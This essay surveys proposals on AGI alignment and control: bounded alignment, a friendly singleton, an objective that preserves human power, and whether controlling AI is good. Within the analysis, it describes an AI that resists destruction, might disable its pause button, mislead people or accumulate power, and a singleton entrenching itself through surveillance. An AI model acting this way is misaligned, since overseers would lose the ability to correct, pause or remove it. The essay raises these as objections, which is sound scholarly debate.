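In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) doubts that anyone can rely on an AGI's starting character. He argues that even a robot attendant in a nursing home would have to act without constant instructions, invent plans for unforeseen situations, and keep learning as it worked. These abilities would also allow it to deceive and disobey people. Its "factory settings" for good behaviour might fade as it learned, or it might remove them deliberately. Minai concludes that the most we can expect is bounded alignment, or conduct that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone. We expect no more of well-behaved people and trained animals.

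Minai's argument rules out a guarantee that an AGI will behave well, but it doesn't rule out an AGI whose character people can rely on. A human nurse could also deceive patients, but a good one rarely does. Developers now train a model on huge amounts of data and correct its behaviour afterwards, and Minai compares this to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves. He would instead teach an AGI values in stages from the beginning, as parents teach children, until breaking them became "mentally intolerable" to it. He admits that even values learned this way might fail under stress.

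The main objection is that "almost always" and "almost everyone" may not be good enough. Minai expects millions or billions of AGI agents. If a million agents each made 1,000 decisions a day and 99.999% of these were acceptable, 10,000 a day would still be unacceptable. "Almost everyone" could also leave out 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people.

Societies survive similar failings in people because no individual is much stronger than everyone else. Minai concedes that we may be unable to constrain the attitudes of far more intelligent agents, just as chimpanzees cannot constrain ours. He thinks people must either live with this risk or hope that true AGI never arrives.

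### A friendly singleton

The blogger Scott Alexander hopes for an AGI that nobody could restrain. In his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), Moloch, an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children, stands for competition that makes everyone give up things they value. In one example, a lake has 1,000 fish farms that each earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, so one farmer after another does so until all the profits are gone.

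A government could make the farmers run their filters, but nobody has that kind of power over civilisation as a whole. Alexander's solution is a superintelligence with human values, which he calls a Gardener. Coherent extrapolated volition is one proposal for what those values should be. The Gardener would reverse premise 3, because this AGI would determine what the larger system did.

Bostrom (2005) classes such a ruler as a singleton in *What is a Singleton?*, meaning an agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A friendly superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could each be a singleton. Any of them could stop arms races, and could keep evolution from leading people to a terrible outcome by changing which traits help individuals succeed. A singleton need not manage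 everyday life. A superintelligent one might be almost undetectable, enforcing a few background rules while people pursued their own goals.

Perhaps people could escape Moloch without a Gardener. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic and suggests assuming that people are 95% selfish rather than completely selfish. Suppose this means that a farmer minds another farmer losing a dollar as much as losing five cents himself. His waste costs him and the other 999 farmers $1 each, which together bothers him as much as losing about $51. He would still switch off a $300 filter, but he would keep a $40 one. A little kindness can therefore solve some of these problems, but others need cheaper filters or an enforced rule.

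The main objection to a singleton is that people could never take back control if it turned out badly. Bostrom notes that when a single state fails, its people may emigrate, other states may overtake it or intervene, and more successful societies give reformers a model to follow. A bad singleton would have none of these safeguards, and it might last forever because it could use surveillance and mind control to prevent any challenge. *Earth*, a response to Alexander on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, adds that competition at the largest scales has so far been the only robust cure for systems that decay from within.

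Bostrom replies in part that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies. It could also promise to rule for 50 years and then hold a vote on whether to continue. But only a good singleton would keep such a promise, so the promise would not protect people from a bad one. Designers who wanted a friendly singleton would have to get its character right the first time.

### An AGI that preserves human power

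Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, suggest making human power the AI's goal. Their AI would use a model of how people behave when they have various goals, and would try to keep many possible goals within their reach. It would not need to know what anyone actually wants.

The calculation starts with each person's chance of reaching each possible goal, C, which is lower if the goal takes longer to reach. If each step of delay reduces C by 10%, a goal that the person is certain to reach in two steps has a C of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The person's power, in bits, is

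I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum covers all the goals and ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural choice for ζ. A person who can choose any of four goals and be sure of reaching it at once has log₂4 = 2 bits of power. If each goal had only a 50% chance of success, the sum would be 4 × 0.5² = 1, and the person would have no bits. The formula therefore values a few reliable options more than many doubtful ones.

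The next step combines the power of different people:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum now covers everyone and ξ, which is positive, determines how strongly the formula protects the weakest. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one had 4 bits and the other none, P would be about −0.09, although the total number of bits would be the same. No gain for the stronger person, however large, could make up for leaving the other with no bits.

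Finally, the AI considers the future:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ].

Here Pₜ is the value of P after t steps, the sum runs over present and future steps, and E is the average over the ways the future might go. Because γ is below 1, later steps count for less. A higher η gives more weight to periods when people have little power, and a higher ρ makes the AI more averse to uncertainty. The AI usually chooses actions that lead to a higher L, but Heitzig and Potham do not want it to maximise L completely, because the formula may leave out something important about power.

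They derive several predictions from small mathematical models:

- **The AI would limit the number of options it offers.** Under one model of human error, the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how accurately a person chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six. A person would pick the intended option about 60% of the time from six, but only 7% of the time from 100.
- **It would sometimes ask people to confirm an order.** If people make mistakes 10% of the time and delay matters little, it would ask once. In their example, this raises a person's discounted chance of getting the intended result from about 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice would lower it slightly.
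- **It would make binding commitments.** People can plan better when they know how the AI will respond.
- **It would usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it.** Destroying it would permanently remove the help it gives them. It might also disable the pause button if people relied on it heavily or were likely to press the button often.

The last prediction leads to the main objection, that the AI would decide when people may overrule it. If its model of the world were wrong, people might have good reason to destroy it, and it would use the same faulty model to stop them. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to "wishful thinking". They also think the AI might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them cooperate, or might gain more power for itself than it gave to them. They have not yet tested the objective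 in experiments.

The formula may also undervalue decisions that people make together. Suppose millions of people vote on a law, and each is equally likely to vote either way. Each voter has about a 50% chance of getting the law if they want it, and about a 50% chance of stopping it if they don't. With ζ = 2, these two goals contribute 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 to the sum. If the AI imposed the law without a vote, they would contribute 1² + 0² = 1, so each voter's measured power would be higher if the AI decided for them. Heitzig and Potham mention measuring the power of groups instead. The voters as a group can bring about either result, so the two goals would contribute 1² + 1² = 2 before a vote, compared with 1 if the AI imposed the law.

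### Whether control over AI is always good

All these proposals treat a loss of human control as a drawback, even when it is worth accepting. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, argues that more control is not always better and may not even be safer. He borrows Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order, so it stops abruptly in the middle of a motorway when a passenger tells it to stop.

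Nyholm is more interested in whether control is good or bad in itself. Many philosophers admire self-control for its own sake, whereas one adult's control over another is usually wrong even if it does no further harm. So whether it is good to control an AI system may depend on what the system is. If it works as an extension of its users' agency, controlling it is a kind of self-control. A hospital that loses control of such a system is a little like a driver who gets drunk and loses control of the car.

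But if an AI system were a person, or represented one, controlling it could be wrong even though failing to control it could be dangerous. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons. He still thinks complete control over a very humanlike robot would symbolise something ugly, and he advises engineers not to build such robots without a strong reason.

In a 2023 reply, which Chin and colleagues summarise, Vacek recommends considerable but limited control over an AGI. People rarely want complete control of anyone, and some control over others is acceptable. A head teacher can require a teacher to turn up and teach the syllabus, but cannot choose the teacher's religion. People could similarly control an AGI's work without controlling everything about it.

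The comparison has a weakness, because a teacher agrees to the job and can resign. An AGI that was a person might not have agreed to its role or be able to leave it, so limited control could still wrong it. Nyholm's dilemma also does not show that people would be safe without control. If an AGI were a person, designers would have a moral reason to rely on its character, but this would not make its character more reliable.

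### Well cared for but deciding nothing

Suppose an AGI ends poverty, cures most diseases and prevents every war. It is kind to everyone, but it makes all laws and plans all cities, and nobody's opinion makes any difference. Chin and colleagues describe three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024. AI systems can dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get desirable things, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. The people in this world can get most of what they want, but they are disenfranchised.

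The AGI is not friendly in the sense of being obedient. Whether it is good for people depends partly on why self-government matters. One reason is that it tends to produce good results, because people usually know their own needs and voters can remove a bad government. Making decisions may also be good for people's health and happiness. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin encouraged some residents of an American nursing home to make their own decisions and gave each of them a plant to look after. Other residents got plants that the nurses watered. The first group became happier and more active, although the study was small and covered only one home.

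If self-government matters only for such reasons, an AGI could in principle provide all its benefits. The world would then be friendly if the AGI asked people what they need, governed so well that nobody had cause to remove it, and left them enough small decisions to keep them cheerful.

Other people value self-government for itself. Nyholm cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who lists "control over one's environment," including taking part in politics, among ten capabilities that belong to a good and dignified life. She considers this control good as an end, not only as a means. On this view, people in the AGI's world have lost something even if they never notice.

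How much people lose under an AGI's rule depends on how much self-government is worth. Suppose life in the AGI's world scores 9 out of 10 for health, comfort and happiness, and life in a world that people govern scores 7. The AGI's world is still better if self-government is worth 1 extra point in itself, but worse if it is worth 3. Even someone who values self-government highly could accept an AGI's rule if the world would otherwise score 2 because of war and disease.

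People could also govern themselves in most matters without controlling the AGI. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity might stay in control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Farmers decide what to grow without controlling the weather. An AGI that prevented only nuclear war and engineered plagues could leave people to make their own laws. But somebody would have to decide the limits of its authority, and if the AGI decided, it could extend them whenever it saw a new danger.

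People might also choose to hand power to an AGI. In England, an adult can give someone a lasting power of attorney, which lets that person make decisions for them, and can cancel it at any time while they still have the mental capacity to do so. A vote to hand power to an AGI could be reversible in the same way. People would then still govern themselves, but only if the AGI gave power back when they asked. An irreversible vote would bind people who were not yet born when it took place. For anyone who values self-government for itself, people's ability to take power back is part of what makes an AGI friendly.
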